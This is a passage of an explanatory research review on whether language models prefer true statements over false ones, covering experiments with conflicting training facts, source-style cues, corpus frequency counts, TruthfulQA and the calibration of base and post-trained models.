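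The model seems to have reached that result by staying uncertain about individual people, rather than by being certain of the first version for half of them and of the second for the rest. The researchers converted the activations at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers into probabilities for the next word, both for this model and for a copy trained on only one version per person. Up to about layer 40, both models became steadily more certain. After that, the copy continued towards complete certainty, while the model trained on conflicting versions became less certain again as probability moved to competing words.

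Both versions remain available inside the model. Pham and colleagues changed the answer from the second version to the first by replacing the output of one late layer with that of the copy. This worked in 21% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% to 67% for the other models. When they targeted 30 attention heads, which are smaller components within the layers, it worked in 68% of cases for GPT-2 XL and up to 98% for another model. They conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve the two versions, and that the stronger signal determines the output. Similarly, the arithmetic model's activations contained both the true and the false answer.

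Neither version of an invented biography is true, so this experiment cannot show a preference for truth. Pham and colleagues also ran a version with real-world facts, pairing 1,000 contexts with altered copies. Each model produced the altered fact in 468 to 498 cases, again close to half. The original fact was not always true, because the dataset includes disputed facts and facts that change over time. The extra training was also heavy (GPT-2 XL went through its text 40 times) and could have overwhelmed what the models already knew. Still, the results show no sign that the original fact had a large advantage.

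### Adding style and spelling

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, used the same kind of conflict but gave each version its own style. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two incompatible accounts of each one's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Each account appeared in five biographies, with one account written in the style of a newspaper, for example, and the other in the style of a novel. They trained LLaMA-2-7B further on these texts, then compared the probabilities of short sentences stating each version.

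| First version | Second version | Sentences where the first version is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

Formal styles beat informal ones, and two styles of similar formality did equally well. The results varied considerably by type of fact, with the newspaper version beating the novel version on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. Other models also preferred newspapers to social media, at rates from 57% for one Chinese model to 77% for Pythia-6.9B, and among the Pythia models the preference grew with model size.

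These percentages measure how often one version was more probable, not by how much, so the probabilities could still be close to the training frequencies.

These results differ from the textbook and forum example, where the cue was part of the prompt. Li and colleagues tested with plain sentences in neither style, so a model that matched frequencies perfectly would favour neither version. One possible explanation for the preference is that plain sentences look more like news than fiction. But when the researchers rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version on 64.8% of them. Another possibility is that, after only five passes through the data, the model may have memorised the easier version better. In separate runs without any conflict, it learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles and ended with higher accuracy.

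### How a source can earn an advantage

Li and colleagues think these preferences come from pretraining, where formal text more often agrees with the rest of the corpus. They tested this idea with cues the model could not have learned before. Each biography began with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A or B, and the two groups always disagreed.

For some people, the researchers added more biographies with no source, which supported either A's version or B's. For the remaining people, each version had exactly one biography. Any preference about these people had to come from how well the sources had agreed with other text about the first group.

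When the extra biographies supported A and B equally, the model gave A's version the higher probability about half of the time. When most of them supported A, it gave A's version the higher probability in most of the tied cases as well, and the effect grew with the imbalance. The effect also appeared when all the biographies cited the same publication and the groups differed only in whether its volume number was above or below 1,000. When the source came at the end of the biography, the activations no longer separated the two groups. A language model processes text from left to right, so a source that comes after the facts can't affect its predictions of them.

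The preference for newspapers was just as easy to change. It disappeared when the newspaper and novel versions had equal support, and reversed when nine out of ten biographies supported the novels. All these experiments used further training. Li and colleagues did not repeat them in pretraining because of the cost, so their explanation of the original preference remains a hypothesis.

It nonetheless suggests how a model could favour the truth when true and false answers are equally common. Suppose such ties occur on only a few questions, and most text is right about most questions. From the questions without ties, the model could learn which sources tend to agree with the majority. If it then favoured those sources on the tied questions, it would favour the truth there too, provided that the same sources were reliable on both kinds of question.

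This depends on an imbalance elsewhere in the corpus. If true and false answers were equally common for every question, and the false ones were as consistent with each other as the true ones, agreement with other text would not distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. We would then expect the even split with equal support. If most of the text on a subject repeated the same misconceptions, the sources that repeated them would have the advantage. A preference for truth without such cues would need a different explanation, such as correct answers being easier to compress.

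### Cues that lead away from the truth

After training, models also respond to sources named in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 instruction-tuned models pairs of tables that disagreed about one attribute of a fictional person, place or thing. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when each table had a named source. Eleven of the models favoured both governments and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. Every pair appeared in both orders, so position in the prompt couldn't explain these results.

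The facts in that study were invented, so we can't say whether the preference made the models more accurate. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used questions with known answers and attributed a wrong answer to a source with a stated reliability. Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as right 20% of the time, 8.8% at 50%, and 58.6% at 90%. The corresponding rates for Claude were 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. The paper points out that adopting the answer need not be a mistake, because what a source says is evidence if the source is right 90% of the time. The source was actually wrong every time, but the prompt didn't indicate this.

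## What happens in real training text, where the balance has to be counted?

In Krestnikov's experiments, the program that writes the corpus sets the ratio of true to false answers. Nobody sets that ratio for web text, so researchers have to count to learn whether the true and false versions of a claim are equally common there, and it isn't obvious what they should count.

The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. A web corpus might contain sentences like these:

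| Sentence | Asserts that Sydney is the capital | Mentions Australia and Sydney | Continues "the capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | yes | yes | yes |
| Politicians govern Australia from its capital, Sydney. | yes | yes | no |
| Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is Sydney. | no | yes | yes |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney," lied the spy in the novel. | no | yes | yes |
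| The capital of Australia is not Sydney. | no | yes | no |
| Sydney is the largest city in Australia. | no | yes | no |

All six sentences mention both places, but only two assert the mistake. Three, including a correction and a line of fiction, would teach a model to continue the prompt with "Sydney". A model could therefore match frequencies perfectly and still give the false answer more probability than the number of people who assert it would suggest. Searching for the exact phrase doesn't count the assertions correctly either, because it misses paraphrases.

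Some statements conflict even though each was true when it was written. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives the example of the British prime minister, who was Boris Johnson in text from 2020 and Rishi Sunak in text from late 2022. If we ignored dates when counting true and false statements, we would count one of these answers as false.

Outsiders usually can't count the true and false statements in a model's training text, because most developers don't publish it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), a study of where models learn medical information, lists the pretraining data of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as unknown. Researchers therefore rely on a few public corpora, such as Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), and on models trained on them, such as OLMo.

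### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They used a program that recognises names and links them to database entries. It took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a 128-core machine.

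To check the counts, they took 300 questions and read one matching document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were no use. The counts are accurate enough to distinguish a question with ten relevant documents from one with ten thousand, but far too crude to establish that two answers are equally common. The method would also work worse for false answers, because a page that debunks a myth mentions the same names as a page that spreads it.

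Newer tools make it easier to search training text. Jia and colleagues used What's In My Big Data, which counts keywords in public corpora and retrieves the documents that contain them, to study medical abbreviations. Raw counts of these can mislead because "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California. For each abbreviation, they had GPT-4o read up to 500 documents and judge which ones used the medical meaning, then scaled the count accordingly. Even this rough check made the counts more informative, raising their rank correlation with the models' accuracy from 0.44–0.66 to 0.56–0.72.

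### Does frequency drive the answers?

Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when the corpus had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it had around ten thousand. People who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rarer facts were not inherently harder.

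They also tested the effect directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public corpus, removing every relevant document for a sample of questions, and training it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few. Removing the documents shrank the corpus by about 30% and made the second model slightly worse in general, so they compared the two models only on the affected questions.

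These results show that models learn a fact better when more documents mention it. They don't show what happens when a true answer competes with a false one, because Kandpal and colleagues counted only documents with the right answer. A question with ten thousand such documents might also have ten that give a wrong answer, or nine thousand.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) compared rival answers in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They studied BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. They suspected that a model asked where Barack Obama was born might ignore the word "born" and choose the place that appears most often in the same sentence as his name, such as Chicago.

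For each subject, they compared the answer that appeared with it most often to the second most frequent one, and adjusted for how often each pair occurred. Appearing most often with the subject raised an answer's chance of being predicted by 18.5 percentage points in the standard BERT model and 19.8 points in a larger one. The effect was only 5.8 points in a version of RoBERTa, a similar model, that they trained themselves. In a hypothetical model that always gave the right answer, the effect would have been only 0.2 points, so knowing the facts can't explain these results.

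Some of the test sentences changed or reversed the meaning. In one example, a model filled in "France" after both "Paris, the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of". If models learn from co-occurrence in this way, a corpus full of corrections could strengthen the associations that the corrections deny. But the effect varied by type of fact, from almost nothing for occupations to about 58 points for capitals. Elazar and colleagues also inferred causation without retraining the models on altered text, so they had to assume that they had accounted for every common cause, which they call a strong and untestable assumption.

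Both studies used models that are now old. Later work with open corpora still finds a link between frequency and accuracy, but shows that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Jia and colleagues estimated that 844 documents in Dolma, which overlaps heavily with LLaMA's training text, used "AMA" to mean "advanced maternal age". LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters never expanded it correctly, while those with 33 and 65 billion did so 77% and 94% of the time. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) uses name counts from Dolma to study newer OLMo models, and attributes differences in how they treat logically equivalent facts to how often the names occur.

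### When common facts crowd out rare ones

A model can also give a high probability to a false answer that nobody has written. In the *PretrainRL* example, sentences about Brand A's red shoes outnumber those about Brand B's blue ones by a thousand to one. A model that ignored the brand would have an average loss only 0.0079 higher than a model that learned both colours, so training on these sentences does little to make a model learn Brand B's colour.

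Liu and colleagues blame such imbalances for many factual errors, which they describe as combinations of "low-probability truth" and "high-probability falsehood". But the imbalance is between facts about different subjects, not between true and false versions of the same claim. In the example, every statement about Brand B is true, yet the model still gets the brand's colour wrong.

Liu and colleagues argue for this explanation without counting claims in a pretraining corpus. They note that the corpus is usually unavailable and that popularity is hard to measure in irregular text. They ask the model a question with a known answer and list its likely answers using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations. They then treat any wrong answers on the list as targets for correction.

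Their remedy combines direct preference optimization with ordinary next-word training on the right answers. Direct preference optimization increases the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. But when the right answer starts with a very low probability, this method tends to lower the wrong answer's probability without raising the right one's, which is why they add the next-word training.

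| Accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions | Qwen3-4B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Preference training alone | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Next-word training alone | 30.0% | 13.4% |
| Both together | 37.7% | 50.2% |

The combination did much better than either part alone. But it needs a list of right answers, so it supplies information about truth that ordinary pretraining lacks. The results show that developers can correct these probabilities, but they don't show that a model would give true statements higher probability on its own.

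### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests the opposite situation, where people often repeat the false answer. It has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. These errors are coherent because many people make the same mistake.

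If models match frequencies, a larger model should repeat these mistakes more often, because it fits the training text better. Lin and colleagues found this pattern. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model sixty times smaller. When asked about the smashed mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered seven years of bad luck, while the version with 6.7 billion answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The best model overall answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

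They also scored the probabilities directly. For each question, they added up the model's probabilities for the true reference answers and divided by the total for all the reference answers, true and false. This resembles the aggregate share, but covers only the answers they wrote down. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and larger models again did worse.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions could have contributed to this result. They tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then used what they learned to write another 380. Some questions might therefore exploit other weaknesses of large models, such as trouble with unusual wording. But larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole effect.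 The frequency explanation still rests on a judgement about what people write, because Lin and colleagues looked for misconceptions but didn't count how often each answer appeared in text.

The original trend no longer holds among the leading models. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. That model had further training after pretraining, so we can't tell from its score whether larger base models still favour misconceptions. The questions have also been public since 2021, and newer models may have been trained on them.

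Another problem with the multiple-choice scores is that the true answers can often be guessed without the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier using only six surface features, such as length and the number of negative words, could still pick out the true answers in this version with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the most useful feature, which fits the warning by Joshi and colleagues that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA.

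### Claims near an even split

Jia and colleagues come closest to counting true and false versions in natural text. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and searched three public corpora for documents that mention both parts of each claim. For each claim and corpus, they took up to 100 documents in which the keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other, and GPT-4o classified each document as for the claim, against it or unknown. The table shows the share in favour for some of these claims, excluding unknowns.

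| Disputed claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoridated water increases cancer risk | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy, a dietary regimen, treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% |

The claims about Gerson therapy and antiperspirant are close to balanced in all three corpora, but the estimates are rough. A sample of 100 documents has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when the true share is near 50%, and leaving out the unknowns makes it wider. An estimate of 52% is therefore compatible with a true share from about 42% to 62%.

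The models' answers depended on how the question was asked. When Jia and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the responses denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question assumed that the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 54% denied it and 31% supported it. The rank correlation between a claim's share of supporting documents and the models' tendency to endorse it was 0.28, which could easily be chance with only 12 claims.

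This doesn't show what a base model does with a balanced claim. All the models had further training on instructions, and Jia and colleagues graded the text of their answers instead of measuring probabilities. The supporting documents also came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research. A model could use differences in source to tell the two sides apart even when they are equally common.

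No published study seems to have selected natural facts whose true and false versions are about equally frequent and then measured a base model's probabilities for them, though one may exist. The necessary corpora and models are available, but the counting would have to be much more precise. If a model gave the true version a probability of 0.55, that could reflect a preference for truth, or the true version could make up 55% of the relevant passages. Estimating that share to within one percentage point would take about 9,600 classified passages per claim. Classification errors could also skew the estimate. A classifier that missed 10% of the supporting passages and counted 2% of the opposing ones as supporting would make an even split look like 46% to 54%.

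The study would also have to separate assertions from quotations, denials and fiction, and count each passage as many times as the model saw it in training. It would need to count the most common false answer and all the false answers together, because the model's probability can be split among them. Questions with two specific rival answers, such as two dates, would work better than disputed medical claims, where the true version is usually a denial and so differs in form from the false one.

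It would also help to include claims with many ratios of true to false statements, matched for total frequency and type of source. If models only match frequencies, the probability of the true answer should follow its share of the text, whether that share is 30%, 50% or 70%. If they favour the truth for some other reason, true answers should get more probability than false answers with the same share.

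## What do calibration studies of pretrained models show?

Researchers have tested the calibration of many base models on exam, trivia and maths questions. They haven't counted how often each answer appears in the training text, so the true answer may be far more common than the false ones for one question and far rarer for another.

An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), found that the probabilities of question-answering models such as T5 did not reliably match how often the models were right. Phrasing each answer in several ways improved the match, which suggests that the probabilities depended partly on wording.

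### Lettered answers and P(True)

A change of format produced much better results. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the possible answers with letters in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters. For a question about the first president of the United States, the options might be (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and the model only has to produce "(B)". Each option takes a single token, so differences in length and wording no longer distort the scores.

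In this format, the largest model's probabilities were close to its accuracy on BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tests, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Calibration usually improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It got worse when the model had to write out the whole answer.

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by picking the best listed option, without judging whether any is true. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

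The models did better when they had to judge one answer at a time. For each BIG-Bench question, the researchers took the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the models separately whether each was true or false, so half of the proposed answers were true. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The models' accuracy was better than chance and rose with size, so they were not simply giving every answer a probability of 0.5, which would also be calibrated on this test.

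True and false answers are equally common in this test set, but that doesn't make them equally common in the training data. The wrong answers also came from lists of options, and many must have been easy to reject. They may rarely have appeared as answers in the training text.

The researchers called the probability of "True" in this format P(True), and they also used it to have models evaluate their own answers. A model first answered an open-ended question, and the researchers then asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was true. They did this for trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, missing words in passages and short computer programs.

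With one fixed prompt for all tasks, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but its values were badly calibrated. For example, almost all answers to arithmetic questions scored above 0.5. With 20 examples from the same task, calibration became reasonable while the AUROC changed less, so the examples seem to have corrected the scale of the values more than their ranking. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

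Models of every size were worse at judging answers from larger models than from smaller ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be near the limit of what it can tell apart, or that the model may be overconfident about them. The problem seems to persist in newer models, judging by the title of a more recent paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

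The researchers also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. On new trivia questions, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. On missing-word questions, a type absent from training, the AUROC was only 0.606, and the predicted probabilities of a correct answer were far too low.

The study compared two models with 12 billion parameters and different pretraining text to test whether their predictions reflected only how hard a question was. On questions that only the first model got right, its average prediction was 0.463 and the second model's was 0.409. On questions that only the second model got right, the first model's average was 0.408 and the second's was 0.477. So confidence depends partly on what each model has learned, though the difference is small.

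### What post-training changes

These results are all for base models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well, using multiple-choice questions with four lettered options. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the report's graphs, describe the pretrained model as well calibrated, and Kalai and Vempala note that its calibration error rose after reinforcement learning.

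*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports calibration on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Similar probabilities can therefore be much less reliable from one model than from another, though these figures don't compare stages of training.

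Kadavath and colleagues also looked at models that they had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Calibration at first appeared very poor, but a single correction repaired most of it on three different tests. The correction raises the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. At temperature T, an option with probability p_i gets

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

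Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of T = 2.5, which turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.86 and 0.14. This correction never changes the order of the options for a question, and on true/false questions it leaves the AUROC unchanged. In this case, then, reinforcement learning had mostly made the probabilities too extreme. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix.

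Some researchers now use the base model to calibrate the post-trained one. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes one such method, which works without changing the post-trained model's parameters. The paper adds that calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Counting answers by meaning

People seldom ask questions with lettered options. For open questions, where one answer can take many forms, Nakkiran and colleagues estimate a model's confidence by sampling:

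1. They put a question to the model after five worked examples and draw 50 answers at temperature 1, which means that each string comes up with the probability that the model gives it.
2. They group the answers by meaning. For maths problems, a program extracts and compares the final results. For other questions, a second language model shortens each answer and decides which ones are equivalent.
3. The largest group's share of the 50 answers is the model's confidence, and the model counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer.

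If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", ten mean "Rome" and five mean "Berlin", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. The researchers then check, over many questions, whether the largest group is right about 70% of the time when its share is about 0.7. They measure calibration error with a smoothed ECE, which replaces the separate bins with a moving average.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word an answer in many ways without being uncertain about it. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier sampled 200 answers per question and measured how much the text varied. On trivia, answers tended to vary more when the model was wrong. But on programming tasks, larger models wrote many different programs that all worked, so variety became a less reliable sign of error as the models improved.

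### From a lower loss to calibration

Pretraining never rewards a model for answering "Paris" the right share of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues still expect the model to be calibrated, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by a calculable amount if it adjusted its confidence.

Take all the questions on which the largest group has a share c, and suppose that the reference answer falls in that group a fraction a of the time. Now multiply the probability of every string in the group by e^β and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The average loss on these questions changes by

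$$\Delta L(\beta) = \ln\bigl(1 + c\,(e^{\beta} - 1)\bigr) - a\beta$$

The first term comes from the rescaling, which affects every answer. The second comes from the extra probability that goes to the reference answer when it is in the group. At β = 0, the slope is c − a. If the model is 70% confident (c = 0.7) but only 60% accurate (a = 0.6), the slope is 0.1, so a slightly negative β reduces the loss. The loss is lowest at e^β = 0.643, where the group's share of the probability has fallen to exactly 0.6 and the loss is about 0.023 lower per question. If c and a are equal, the slope is zero and no value of β reduces the loss.

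Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version of this result, that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. The adjustment can be different at each level of confidence, so underconfidence on one set of questions can't offset overconfidence on another.

The proof doesn't show that real models reach this state. That conclusion also requires assuming that pretraining makes such easy improvements, which is much weaker than assuming that the model has found the lowest possible loss. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the assumption plausible but have only partial theoretical support for it.

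They then have to explain when the adjustment is easy. A language model can't directly reduce the probability of a meaning, because it produces one token at a time. An answer that means Paris might start with "Paris" or with "The". Let g be the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group if it continues with a given token. The adjustment then multiplies that token's probability by

$$1 + g\,(e^{\beta} - 1)$$

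before rescaling. With e^β = 0.643, the factor is 0.643 for "Paris", where g is 1, and 1 for "Rome", where g is 0. If "The" leaves the chance of a Paris answer at 0.7, its factor is 0.75. The average factor is also 0.75, so after rescaling "The" keeps its old probability, "Paris" loses some and "Rome" gains some.

The model can make this change only if it can estimate g, which means predicting its likely answer before writing it. That is plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a maths problem that takes a page of working.

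### Which models were calibrated

The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately, whether in a word or a sentence. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise cross-entropy loss, or when a model reasons step by step before answering (chain of thought).

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets contained maths problems, one contained trivia, and one contained factual questions chosen for their difficulty. Nearly all the base models that gave short or one-sentence answers were well calibrated. The table gives the errors of three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on mostly competition-level maths problems.

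| Type of model | Short or one-sentence answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.017 to 0.031 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.49 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model is almost always certain and almost always wrong. Some of the figures for instruction-tuned models may exaggerate the problem, though. Qwen models often wrote out their working when the prompt asked for a short answer, and the researchers discarded those responses, so the remaining ones may not be typical.

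Base models that used chain of thought were underconfident instead, which is another case of mass splitting. On school maths problems, the most common answer among the 50 attempts was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest majority or less. If 30 of the 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the confidence is 0.6, although choosing the most common answer would succeed almost every time.

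Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained further on example responses were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. Training on example responses still uses cross-entropy loss, so the result fits the theory.

The researchers also tested the condition that a model can predict its own answers in advance. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to state immediately which answers the model would give to school maths problems, and how often. Models that could learn this were well calibrated, while those that couldn't, which were mostly using chain of thought, had larger calibration errors. The test can therefore predict calibration without any information about which answers are correct.

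Small base models were calibrated about as well as large ones, unlike in the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues. But a small model can be calibrated in this sense by giving scattered answers to questions it can't answer, because its low confidence then matches its low accuracy.

### False statements without false text

A calibrated base model that lacks a fact still spreads probability over false answers. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models produce plausible falsehoods even when their training text contains none. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

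The argument relates generating text to a simpler task, the is-it-valid test. It divides all plausible strings into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. Half of the test strings come from the training text, which is assumed to be entirely valid. The other half are drawn from E, with each error equally likely to be selected. The language model classifies a string as valid if it assigns the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E, and as an error otherwise.

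Let err_iiv be the fraction of test strings that this classifier gets wrong, and err the fraction of the model's own output that consists of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where δ is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. This is the gap that must vanish at a minimum of the loss. In the version without prompts, the bound follows in a few steps:

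1. Each error makes up 1/|E| of the errors in the test. If the classifier accepts one, the model must generate it with a probability greater than 1/|E|. So the fraction of test errors that the classifier accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of those errors.
2. The fraction of valid test strings that the classifier rejects equals the share of the training text at or below the threshold. That is at most δ more than the share of the model's output at or below the threshold.
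3. This part of the output contains errors and valid strings. There are at most |V| valid strings in it, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.
4. The two fractions of misclassified strings add up to 2 err_iiv, because each kind of string makes up half of the test. The errors from the first and third steps add up to at most err. Rearranging gives the bound.

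Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The classifier rejects them all and gets half of the test wrong. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. Under the bound, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, of the model's answers must be wrong. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

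A model can avoid such errors by always saying "I don't know", which counts as valid. But if the training text usually gives dates, always saying this makes δ large, and the model no longer fits the text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model's errors are a natural result of calibration, and that post-training can reduce these errors by giving up some calibration.

The strings that the classifier judges in the is-it-valid test are half valid and half invalid, but the training text contains no wrong dates. Even in the test, the right date makes up half of the strings for this person, while each wrong date makes up about 0.14%.

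The bound is also uninformative when there is only one false answer, because with |E| = 1 the term |V|/|E| is at least 1, so the right-hand side can't be above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. It implies that with two options, a model's error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold.

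Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The model can use only the words "out of" to choose an ending, and if the two sentences are equally common, both endings follow those words equally often. It must therefore be wrong at least half of the time. A model that could use the first word would not have this problem, so the tie here comes from the trigram model's short context.

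### Facts that appear once

The earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala estimates how often a model will lack an arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. It uses Alan Turing and I. J. Good's result that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many facts appear only once in the training text, there must be many more that don't appear at all. A calibrated model assigns some probability to these unseen facts, but it has no information about which of the possible statements are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

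Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". Let s be the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If s is 20%, the questions are about birthdays and N is ten million, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 15% of the time. The estimate is fairly tight, because the paper also describes a calibrated method that would keep the error rate to about 20%.

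Neither result applies to algebra or other systematic facts, because a model that has learned the rule can solve new problems. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of published papers.

Both results assume that the training text contains no errors. If someone's birthday appears in it once, the true date has a count of one and every false date has a count of zero, so the model's errors come from missing information rather than from frequent falsehoods.

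### When the wrong answer is popular

On most test questions, the right answer is probably also the most common one in the training text. Pretraining teaches models to imitate people, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what humans say.

They did, however, test TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose false answers are widespread. Their larger models were well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the options with letters. Lin and colleagues had found that larger models did worse than smaller ones when they scored answers without showing the alternatives, but this was no longer true with the lettered options.

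This is the closest these studies come to separating truth from popularity, but it has other possible explanations. Listing the options shows the model the true answer and may reveal that the question is a trick. The wording of the original options also gives away many of the answers. When Kadavath and colleagues used worked examples, they took them from the same test, which would show the model that the popular answer tends to be wrong. Good calibration also doesn't require a model to favour the truth, because a model that usually chose the misconceptions could still be calibrated if it did so with low confidence.

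Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on TruthfulQA than on their own question sets, because its answers are not typical of the text that models learn from. They didn't test this. Their theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, so poor calibration on misconceptions would not be evidence against it.

This table shows the results their method would give if a model only matched frequencies in its training text. In each row, every question has the same mix of answers in that text, and the number of samples is large.

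| Answers in the training text | Largest group's share | How often it is right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right, 5% one mistake | 0.95 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 50% right, 50% many different mistakes | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
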